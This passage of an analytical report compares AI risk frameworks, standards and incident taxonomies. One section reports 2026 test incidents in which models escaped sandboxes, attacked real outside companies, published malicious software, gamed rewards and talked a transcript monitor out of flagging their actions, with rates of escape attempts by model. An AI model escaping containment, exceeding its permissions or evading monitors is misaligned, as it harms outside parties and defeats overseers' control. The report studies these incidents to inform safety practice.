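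The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company halted some of the work and let the rest continue under controls it drew up in August. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether those controls count as a Critical standard. OpenAI evidently thinks they do. It restarted its large training run on August 28 and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

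OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On September 28, after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new training practices, some of which the old framework had prompted, and said the company was still working on a successor framework to "codify" them.

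### When models under test entered real systems

In 2026 several models did real damage while companies were testing their dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents across seven test runs. In each test, Claude was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access. But the outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open.

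Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task but couldn't, and then also attacked outsiders.

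The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. They got around the controls isolating them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, which nobody had told them to attack.

A capability framework makes this kind of accident more likely in one respect, because testers switch off the protections a threshold would require in order to find out whether a model has crossed it. Most safeguards at OpenAI's High level apply before release or large-scale internal use, and testing can happen before either. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, and it later wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The gap also had a practical reason, since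 a filter that blocks hacking would block a hacking test.

Capability was a necessary cause in all these cases, since a model can't do this kind of harm unless it can break into systems. But capability doesn't explain why one capable model attacks outsiders and another stops. Anthropic recreated parts of the Hugging Face attack in a simulation and made the exploits easy, so that the result would depend more on willingness than skill. Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to cheat for higher scores carried it out in 38% of runs.

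Two of Anthropic's other simulations point the same way:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in an impossible hacking task | Tried to leave its sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models. It is also the only one that never tried to leave, while Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, tried most often. Ranking the models by capability would almost reverse the order in the second column. The percentages in the first column are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

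The faulty set-up mattered too. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But correct settings would not have prevented two other cases. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorized actions. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed.

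### Which fixes followed which cause

Anthropic changed its mind about the main cause of the incidents. Its July report described them as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. It now says it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

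Researchers replayed the incidents with small changes. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't. A clear statement of what was off limits would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done little for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls both cases misalignment, but they need different fixes, and Opus 4.7's behavior looks at least partly like a mistake about permission.

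These are the main fixes that the two companies reported for each cause:

| Cause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty set-up | Check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable; give limits as instructions | Isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and internal networks |
| Propensity | Repair training tasks that reward cheating; test models on impossible tasks | Train against unsafe shortcuts; require stronger evidence of good behaviour during training |
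| Capability | Keep existing cyber classifiers on generally released models | Add refusals, monitoring and access limits for Astra |

OpenAI's capability measures were tied more to the Critical rating than to the breach. Both companies also added monitors that can stop a model during a test or a training run, whatever the cause of the problem. Neither company reported removing cyber knowledge from its models.

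Anthropic began working on its training tasks before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating. Its later diagnosis gave it a stronger reason to continue this work but could not have started it. The new pre-release tests are a better example of a diagnosis leading to a fix. Anthropic now tests models on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution, which it had never done before.

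A commercial decision had made the problem worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around an obstacle. The company released the other version because staff found it much more usable, and so dropped a measure that addressed the right cause. It now thinks this was a mistake. In a later experiment that gave the model more tasks that rewarded accepting failure, the median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released version.

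Anthropic also checked which of its existing safeguards would have worked. Its cyber classifiers, built to stop hostile users, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, even though no user was hostile. They detect text about hacking, which is much the same whoever wants the hacking done. The classifier that stops coding agents from taking dangerous actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

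A third safeguard, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation convinced the monitor as well. When researchers showed it only the actions and instructions, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. On the worst case, a filter designed for misuse would have succeeded where this misalignment monitor failed.

Adding propensity to a list of capabilities, as the EU code does, would make it harder to overlook the tendencies behind these incidents. OpenAI's 2025 framework already mentions propensity in two of its research categories, which cover deliberately poor performance in tests and undermining safeguards. But Anthropic was already testing for recklessness and had reported milder cases of it. It lacked a test that combined a reckless model with a broken set-up, and listing capabilities, propensities and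 circumstances under separate headings doesn't produce such a test unless somebody thinks to combine them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, now arranges the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This gives testing a clearer place than the earlier table of capabilities did. But OpenAI had already introduced most of these measures in August, so the new arrangement can only influence what it builds next.

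## Product-safety standards, the NIST profile and China's table of risks and measures

People have to decide whose losses count before they can sort risks. Standards for managing organizations start from losses to the organization, while product-safety standards start from harm to people. ISO 31000, the general international risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Two AI standards follow it: ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems. Because the effect can be good or bad, a "risk" can be an opportunity. The ISO/IEC safety guide, the EU's AI Act and ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, all define risk by the probability and severity of harm.

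Leone de Castris says in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* that the two starting points can lead to different strategies, because making a product work as intended is not the same as preventing it from hurting anyone. His example is a system that is technically sound and profitable but addictive for some users. Khlaaf makes a similar point about engineering. To do its job, a self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn. It could do that every time and still cause crashes, so a separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that forced other drivers to brake or swerve hard.

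### Design first, warnings last

Product-safety engineers also have a rule about which measures to try first. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the design. If some risk remains, the manufacturer adds protection, such as a guard or an alarm. Warnings and training for users come last. The AI Act sets a similar order for providers of high-risk AI systems. The reasoning is that a removed hazard can't hurt anyone, whereas a guard can fail and a warning works only if somebody reads it and can act on it.

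Some AI measures are easy to place in this order. Removing weapons data before training is a design change, an output filter is protection, and a notice that a chatbot may be wrong is a warning. Safety training is harder to place because it changes the product itself but usually leaves the dangerous ability in the model, where users may still be able to elicit it. A company that builds on another developer's model may be unable to retrain it, so its design choices are mostly about which data the product reads and what the product is allowed to do.

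Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The software marks people down for career gaps, so it wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, many of them parents who took time off to raise children. They lose an average of €5,000 each, or €5 million in total. Few learn why they were rejected, so legal claims cost the company only €200,000 a year. Rebuilding the software to ignore career gaps would cost it €1 million a year.

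If the company cares only about its own finances, it won't rebuild the software. It might buy insurance or add contract terms that make employers pay for any claims. A product-safety engineer wouldn't count either as risk control, since the software would go on rejecting the same 1,000 people. She would first stop the software from using career gaps. If that didn't solve the problem, she would have a person review qualified applicants with low rankings. Finally, she would tell employers about any remaining weakness.

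Both companies could file the problem under "discrimination" and still choose different measures. In this case, the choice depends more on whose losses count than on how the risks are grouped. The law can lead both companies to the same measure, because if the company had to pay more than a fifth of the applicants' losses, rebuilding would be cheaper than paying. The organizational standards also allow a company to make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess a system's effects on individuals and society. But a company that wants to do the minimum can do less under a definition based on its own objectives.

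### The European standard for the AI Act

That leeway is the main reason the existing ISO standards were not enough for the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The hiring company could follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully and still conclude that its unfair rejections threaten none of its objectives. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are therefore writing a separate standard, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft, uses the product-safety definition of risk and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It mentions ISO 31000 only in an annex for information. Under the draft, damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

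The draft has a provider work through the whole chain from hazard to harm. The provider describes the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and considers how each could put someone in a dangerous situation. It then estimates the risks, reduces them according to a "hierarchy of risk control", judges the remaining risks and keeps collecting information after the product is on sale. Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate or accidental, so it includes careless users, whereas Google DeepMind's misuse category covers only hostile ones.

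CEN-CENELEC would require objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the provider to decide what level is acceptable. So two companies could follow the same steps with the same hiring software and reach opposite conclusions about whether to sell it.

Little of this structure is new. The draft takes definitions from ISO 14971 and from another guide to medical-device standards, so its order of preference comes from older product-safety practice rather than a new analysis of AI. The AI Act then put that approach into law. If European providers start to redesign products where they would once have added a warning, the law will explain the change at least as well as the new standard.

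The standard was still a draft in autumn 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments on it from May 10 to July 9, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives September 11 to November 11 as the period in Germany. Members usually hold a formal vote after such a consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision, which it calls exceptional and temporary, that lets them skip the vote if the consultation goes well and leave the comments for the next version. This gets a standard to companies sooner, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

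A companion standard on quality management is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the standard's approval in June and a publication date of August 4, but lists it as not yet harmonized. Until the European Commission formally recognizes a standard, companies that follow it are not legally presumed to have met the matching parts of the AI Act.

### NIST's twelve risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a looser approach in its 2024 guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), a voluntary companion to a general framework from 2023. The guide names twelve risks and suggests 212 actions, each tagged with the risks it is meant to reduce. NIST labelled each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", deliberately mixing harms, hazards and causes.

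| Risk | What it covers | Nearest type | Tagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content | Hazard | 73 |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or growing attached to it | Cause | 58 |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that are too alike | Harm and hazard | 57 |
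| Information security | AI-assisted hacking, and attacks on AI systems | Hazard and cause | 51 |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly checked data, models or software from suppliers | Cause | 36 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Hazard | 31 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on crime or self-harm | Hazard | 31 |
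| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data | Harm | 29 |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Harm | 28 |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements by a model | Cause | 18 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images without consent | Hazard and harm | 14 |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the resources that models consume | Harm | 4 |

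The numbers add up to more than 212 because an action has about two tags on average. In a footnote, NIST also sorts the same risks into technical faults, misuse by people and effects on society. Data privacy appears in all three groups. A company that gave each group an owner could have three people handling privacy, or nobody handling it because each owner left it to the others.

No heading in the NIST profile covers a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. NIST listed only risks that already had evidence in 2024 and left out those it thought might arise in more advanced systems. The closest heading for the agents that broke into real companies in 2026 would be information security, which mainly describes human attackers.

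### What the 212 actions ask for

NIST arranged the actions under the four functions of its 2023 framework, not under the twelve risks. It lists 72 actions under measuring, 58 under governing, 43 under managing and 39 under mapping, which means working out the context and the possible effects. In most of the actions, a company tests something, writes a policy, keeps records or consults people. Only three explicitly mention filtering a model's inputs or outputs.

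The subjects NIST focused on explain the totals better than the list of risks does. A public working group informed the document, and NIST had limited its focus to four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where a piece of content came from and how people have changed it. Provenance comes up in 36 actions, all tagged information integrity, and these make up almost half of the 73 actions with that tag. Information integrity has the most actions largely because provenance was one of the four subjects, so its lead doesn't show that NIST thought false content was more dangerous than chemical weapons.

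The tags are also rough. One action is for companies to record every risk they can't measure, but its only tag is information integrity. Another has a tag for civil rights violations, which are not among the twelve risks.

The value-chain risk is a cause, and 22 of its 36 actions are about governance. For a company that buys a model, these include keeping a list of approved suppliers, assessing each one's reliability, looking for contract terms that shift liability onto the buyer, and rehearsing what to do if a supplier's system fails. There are also technical actions, such as testing components for malware and poisoned data and retesting a model after adapting it. The emphasis on contracts makes sense because a buyer often can't inspect how a supplier trained its model.

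The actions for obscene content are spread more evenly over the four functions. They include banning such material in the terms of use, checking for it in training data and outputs, installing content filters that cover sexual images of children and intimate images of adults, and considering the health of workers who have to look at explicit material. These images are recognizable in a single output, so a filter is an obvious choice whether the heading names a harm or a hazard.

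None of the 14 actions is to delete such images from the training data, although NIST notes that researchers had found hundreds of known images of child abuse in widely used datasets. An action outside those 14 is to remove material from training data where appropriate, but it mentions weapons information and intellectual property and is tagged only for those. A team that used the tags to look up "obscene content" would find the filter but miss deletion from the training data, the design change a product-safety engineer would try first. Anyone who found such images would presumably delete them anyway, since possessing them is a crime. With a less obvious hazard, a missing tag could easily cause a team to overlook the better measure.

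NIST planned to add risks and actions in later revisions, but the political pressure since then has been to remove some. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile in January 2025, and in July the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. Similar edits to the profile would affect its headings on information integrity, bias and the environment. They would also help test whether the headings influence what companies do. Information integrity is the only tag on 24 actions, and if companies kept tracing content after that heading was removed, it probably wasn't their reason for doing so.

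### China's matching chapters

China's national framework ties measures to risks more closely. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, sorts risks into three groups in one chapter and technical countermeasures into the same three groups in another. It comes from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI and answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

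| Group | Where the risk arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | In the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | False output, poisoned training data, stolen model weights |
| Application | In the way people use the technology | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, easier cyberattacks |
| Derivative | In the wider effects on society | Upheaval in social structures and ethics, loss of human control |

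These groups are based on where risks begin, so the framework is closer to a list of causes than a list of harms. It identifies responsible parties by general role, with duties and a set of guidelines each for model developers, service providers and users.

The pairs of risks and measures are easiest to follow in version 2.0, from 2025, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes at some length. TC260 now lists the weak safety mechanisms of open models among the inherent risks. Users can remove these mechanisms, and the developer can't repair them in every copy. For flaws that spread from open models, TC260 recommends that companies assess the flaws more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, understandably, since an assessment doesn't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

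Version 1.0 of China's framework classed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an application risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. One measure version 2.0 proposed for this risk was to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. That measure changes the model before anyone uses it, even though the risk lies in how people use the model.

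For loss of human control, version 2.0 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. Version 3.0 lists loss of control among the effects on society, but a circuit breaker is an engineering measure inside a running system. In both cases the group reflects where the risk comes from, while the measure acts elsewhere. The matching chapters ensure that every group has some measures but do little to determine which ones.

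Some events also fit several groups. TC260 mentions models that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to score better, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026. It describes this under inherent risks, as behaviour that departs from what the developer expected. Its application risks include agents that launch cyberattacks by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. If such a model also resisted people's attempts to stop it, the derivative risk of losing control would apply too. A safety team that looked up only one heading could miss measures listed under the others.

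### Existing rules or the grouping?

China's existing rules explain more of the framework than its three groups do. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules so far. This concern appears even in the most technical parts of version 3.0. TC260 describes prompt injection as a way to make a model produce illegal information, while elsewhere the worry is mostly about stolen data or hijacked agents. TC260 also lists illegal output among the dangers of poor training data.

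The inherent group includes foreign governments cutting off supplies of chips and software. Such a cutoff is not a flaw in the technology, and Chinese companies and the state bear the direct loss. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it is natural to list a trade restriction alongside a faulty model. The entry shows that this framework, unlike the European draft, is partly about protecting the organizations that build AI.

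The order in which recommendations became standards supports the same conclusion. In January 2025, four months after releasing its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Labels serve the government's long-standing interest in controlling information, but they are also cheap and well understood, so ease may have mattered as much as politics.

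The best evidence that the framework itself leads to new rules comes from how it grades risks. Version 2.0 introduced grades based on how intelligent the AI is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days later, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard on grading. The committee may have planned the two together, in which case the framework did little to cause the standard. The grades also don't depend on which of the three groups a risk is in, so this isn't evidence that the groups themselves influence the rules.

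The framework is not binding, and even a recommendation that becomes a standard may not become a working safeguard. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* is a translation of the country's safety requirements for generative AI services. In a note, the translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, such as keeping personal information out of training data, when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

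Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which is similar to what TC260 recommended for weapons data in version 2.0. Version 3.0 lists the spread of cyberattack skills as a risk, but it appeared only a month before the model's release, which left little time to change what a large model learns. Moonshot might have been extending the earlier advice on weapons to hacking, but its plan to publish the weights is the simpler explanation.

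## The same incidents sorted by harm and by mechanism

The companies and standards bodies that write AI risk frameworks differ in their aims, legal duties and business models as well as in how they organize risks, so it is hard to tell how much their categories affect which mitigations get built. Sorting the same incidents by harm and then by mechanism avoids this problem because only the categories change.

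The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of news reports about harm and near misses involving AI, makes it possible to sort the same incidents by harm and by mechanism. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a harm classification scheme in 2023 and applied it to more than 200 incidents. The database's *List of taxonomies* describes the scheme as covering harms that matter for public policy. The scheme also records the sector in which the system was used. Analysts counted an event as AI harm only if they could directly link the harm to the system's behaviour.

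The researchers kept finding the same few patterns as they traced those links. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) turns these patterns into six mechanisms, which amount to a list of causes.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | What Hoffmann recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Bans where the harm is unacceptable; strict rules and oversight where society accepts it, as in war |
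| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system, against the developer's intent | State-backed hackers used ChatGPT for phishing | Limits on outputs and on access to the most capable models |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards | Backup checks, so that one compromised part can't decide the outcome |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition | Testing, audits and a way to challenge decisions |
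| Failure of human oversight | The person supervising the system doesn't catch or overrule its errors | Drivers who stop watching a partly self-driving car | Interfaces and working conditions that suit human attention |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago that slowed the police response to 911 calls | Impact assessments before deployment |

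CSET hadn't chosen its original cases at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures appeared in 89 of them, so the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%.

In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built one to do harm. The developer of an ordinary image generator can train it to refuse requests for fake nudes, but the developer of an app that exists to make them won't, so a government would have to ban it. For almost a quarter of the sample, then, knowing that someone meant to do harm wasn't enough to choose between these measures, though a company investigating its own model would know more than someone reading the news. The harm is usually easier to identify, and removing a fake image from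 a website helps the victim whoever built the tool.

The counts are a poor guide for dividing an organization's budget. The database depends on journalists, who prefer dramatic events, so Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm. It also misses damage that builds up gradually, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships.

### Three incidents sorted both ways

Three of Hoffmann's cases show how much the choice of heading can matter. In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

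The testing organization ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test for someone else. Immigrants to the UK could use the test to prove they spoke English. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they did so for more than half of the flagged tests and called all the others questionable. The UK government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

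Starbucks used an algorithm to match staffing levels to the number of customers it expected. Workers' shifts kept changing at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely.

Hoffmann sorts these cases only by mechanism, but it is clear what people lost. The measures listed below for each harm are examples of what someone sorting by harm might build.

| Case | Harm | Measures the harm suggests | Mechanism | Measures Hoffmann suggests for the mechanism |
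|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Loss of care | Keep last year's hours until someone has checked a cut; restore hours quickly after an error | AI failure | Better testing; a complaint procedure with human review |
| ETS | Loss of the right to stay in the UK | A supervised retest and an appeal before anyone loses a visa | Failure of human oversight | Account for reviewers' biases and the pressures on them |
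| Starbucks | Unstable income and hours | Minimum notice of shifts; extra pay for late changes | Integration harm | An impact assessment that consults workers |

In the Arkansas case, both headings lead to some way of challenging a decision. For "AI failure", Hoffmann argues that some failures will happen however good the testing is, so the organization using the system should also limit the damage. A list of causes therefore produced a measure on the right of the bow-tie diagram. A good complaint procedure can also act on the left, since one person's complaint may expose the error before it affects others.

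The ETS case shows why human review may not be enough. ETS already had two people checking each flagged recording, and they did little to correct the software. Hoffmann thinks they probably trusted the software's output too much (automation bias) and were reluctant to move far from its first answer (anchoring). An organization that read only her advice on AI failures and added a human reviewer could repeat ETS's mistake. Unlike "loss of the right to stay", the heading "failure of human oversight" draws attention to whether reviewers can disagree with the machine.

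But knowing the mechanism doesn't reliably fix the problem. Hoffmann reports that explaining an AI system's output to reviewers can make their biases worse, and that people who know more about AI sometimes distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. A supervised retest would avoid this because it would produce new evidence about a person's English instead of relying on someone to review the same recording. Here, sorting by harm leads to the more practical measure. A simple check on the totals might also have helped, since a flag applied to 97% of tests is almost useless for identifying who cheated.

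In the impact assessment recommended for Starbucks, the company would look for harms by asking workers and others how the algorithm might affect them, then change the design. A team that starts with the mechanism, "integration harm", knows to look for side effects but not which ones, so it soon needs a list of harms. Starting with "unstable income" lets a team go straight to minimum notice, but only if it already knows about that harm.

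Some incidents also fit more than one mechanism. ETS's software was badly flawed, so the case counts as an AI failure as well, and an analyst who filed it only under AI failures might have fixed the software and kept the same ineffective review. Outsiders rarely know what a company was thinking, so Hoffmann assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, and applies that assumption to Starbucks. If managers had known what the schedules would do to workers and gone ahead anyway, consulting those workers might have changed nothing, and a legal minimum notice period would have been a better remedy.

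These comparisons show that different headings can suggest different measures. They can't show how often this happens, because Hoffmann chose the cases to illustrate her mechanisms and wrote both the categories and the recommendations. She separates misuse from harm by design because they need different interventions, so some match between categories and measures is built in, as it is with Google DeepMind's four areas. A hospital or coffee chain given only the six headings might choose quite different measures.

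A list of dangerous capabilities would probably have missed all three cases, since none of the systems could do anything remarkable. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. She supports this with examples and doesn't calculate a correlation. But the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did depend on advanced hacking skills. Her examples still give a company that buys simple AI tools a good reason not to copy a frontier developer's list of risks.

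### Why the MIT repository has two taxonomies

Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hoped to merge existing lists of AI risks into a single classification. Their repository now contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), reports that the source documents used two kinds of category. Some described broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others named narrower hazards or harms, such as noisy training data. Neither set fitted inside the other, because a broad cause can lead to many of the narrower problems and each of those can have several causes.

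The AI Risk Repository classifies every risk in two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas with 24 subdomains. Users can combine the two, for example to separate deliberate from accidental discrimination.

Simon Mylius has since used automated tools to apply the same taxonomies to 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The table compares these incidents with the 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks in the 2025 version of the repository. The shares for all 1,725 risks may differ a little.

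| Causal category | Risks on published lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by a person | 39% | 28% |
| Caused by an AI system | 41% | 71% |
| Other or unclear | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Other or unclear | 31% | 1% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Other or unclear | 25% | 1% |

Almost a third of the risks on published lists are described without a clear intent, so a company that wanted to sort them into misuse and mistakes, and choose measures accordingly, would have to guess. News reports are much more specific because they describe actual events. They also concern systems already in use, so the 97% figure doesn't mean developers can neglect what happens before deployment, because someone may have chosen the bad training data months before the harm.

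The automatic labels also need care. They mark 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as caused by a person and 8 as "other", so at least 127 intentional incidents must be labelled as caused mainly by an AI system. Few of these can involve an AI system with harmful plans of its own. Many are probably scams or fake videos, for which the software labelled the AI that made the material as the cause instead of the person who asked for it. Someone who relied on that label might try to correct the model's behaviour when vetting its users would help more.

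The domain taxonomy also mixes harms with causes. "Discrimination and toxicity" names harms, "malicious actors and misuse" names a cause, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers both causes and hazards. The Arkansas case would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", which contains 253 of the 988 incidents and doesn't specify who was harmed or what they lost. The Starbucks case fits "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which describes the workers' loss. Comparing the measures in these two domains would therefore not be a fair test of sorting by harm against sorting by cause.

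### What developers write down

Developers' lists of risks differ from researchers' lists and from the record of incidents. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. They used a language model to extract statements about risk, checked samples by hand, and sorted the results by MIT's domains. They did the same with 869 incidents recorded by January 2025. The researchers' column in the table comes from the repository's 2025 version, because Rao and colleagues used an older one with 967 risks.

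| Domain | Researchers' lists | Developers' model cards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 37% | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | under 2% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | under 1% | 2% |

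Developers concentrate on bias and technical errors, which account for about half of the incidents. They say little about misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. This could be because developers can run standard tests for bias or accuracy before publishing a model, but can't easily test how people will misuse it afterward.

Researchers write about effects on society much more often than such effects appear in the incident data. Rao and colleagues regard this as forward-looking, because such effects take time and seldom make the news as single events. That is reasonable, but it means the incident data can't show whether researchers are right to worry. The sorting is uncertain too. In Mylius's later and larger set, malicious actors account for 29% of incidents and discrimination for 22%, the reverse of the order Rao and colleagues found. Scams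 may have become more common, or the two language models may have sorted similar incidents into different domains.

The developers' percentages also count copied text many times. Of the cards with a risk section, 96% had one that exactly duplicated another card's, and Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in this comparison. A warning about bias in one popular model can therefore appear in thousands of adapted versions whose developers never thought about it.

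Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, 52,983 (about 83%) still had the template's request for details and no answer. This is modest evidence against a strong effect of structure, since including a standard heading for risk usually didn't lead developers to write anything under it. However, many people who share free models have no safety team and no legal duty to fill in the form, so a company that has to answer to regulators might respond differently.

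Developers can also give answers under a heading that are too vague to use. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a text-to-video model, which names a hazard but neither a cause nor a harm. The faces could help a criminal impersonate a bank customer or help a government spread propaganda, and these call for different countermeasures. Rao and colleagues want a standard format that requires developers to at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur, which would make it harder to name only the hazard.

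### A catalogue of measures without their risks

The MIT group's other catalogue, the 831 mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected from 13 documents, looks like the obvious place to find out which measures follow from which risks. It sorts the measures by type of action:

| Type | Share of the 831 | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 36% | Testing and auditing, data governance |
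| Governance and oversight | 30% | Risk management, board oversight |
| Transparency and accountability | 21% | Risk disclosure, system documentation |
| Technical and security controls | 12% | Safety engineering, security of models and infrastructure |
| Unclassified | 2% | Quality assurance, strategy and communications |

NIST's profile for generative AI supplied 203 of the measures and a British government paper on frontier AI supplied 170, together 45% of the total. A different choice of documents could have changed these percentages considerably.

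The catalogue can't yet show whether sorting risks by cause or by harm steers which mitigations get built, because it doesn't record which risk each measure is for. Each entry has only an identifier, a name and a description. Seven of the 13 source documents explicitly match measures to risks, and they supplied 539 of the 831 entries, but someone would have to go back to the documents and add those matches to the catalogue. Saeri and colleagues call this a "critical next step".

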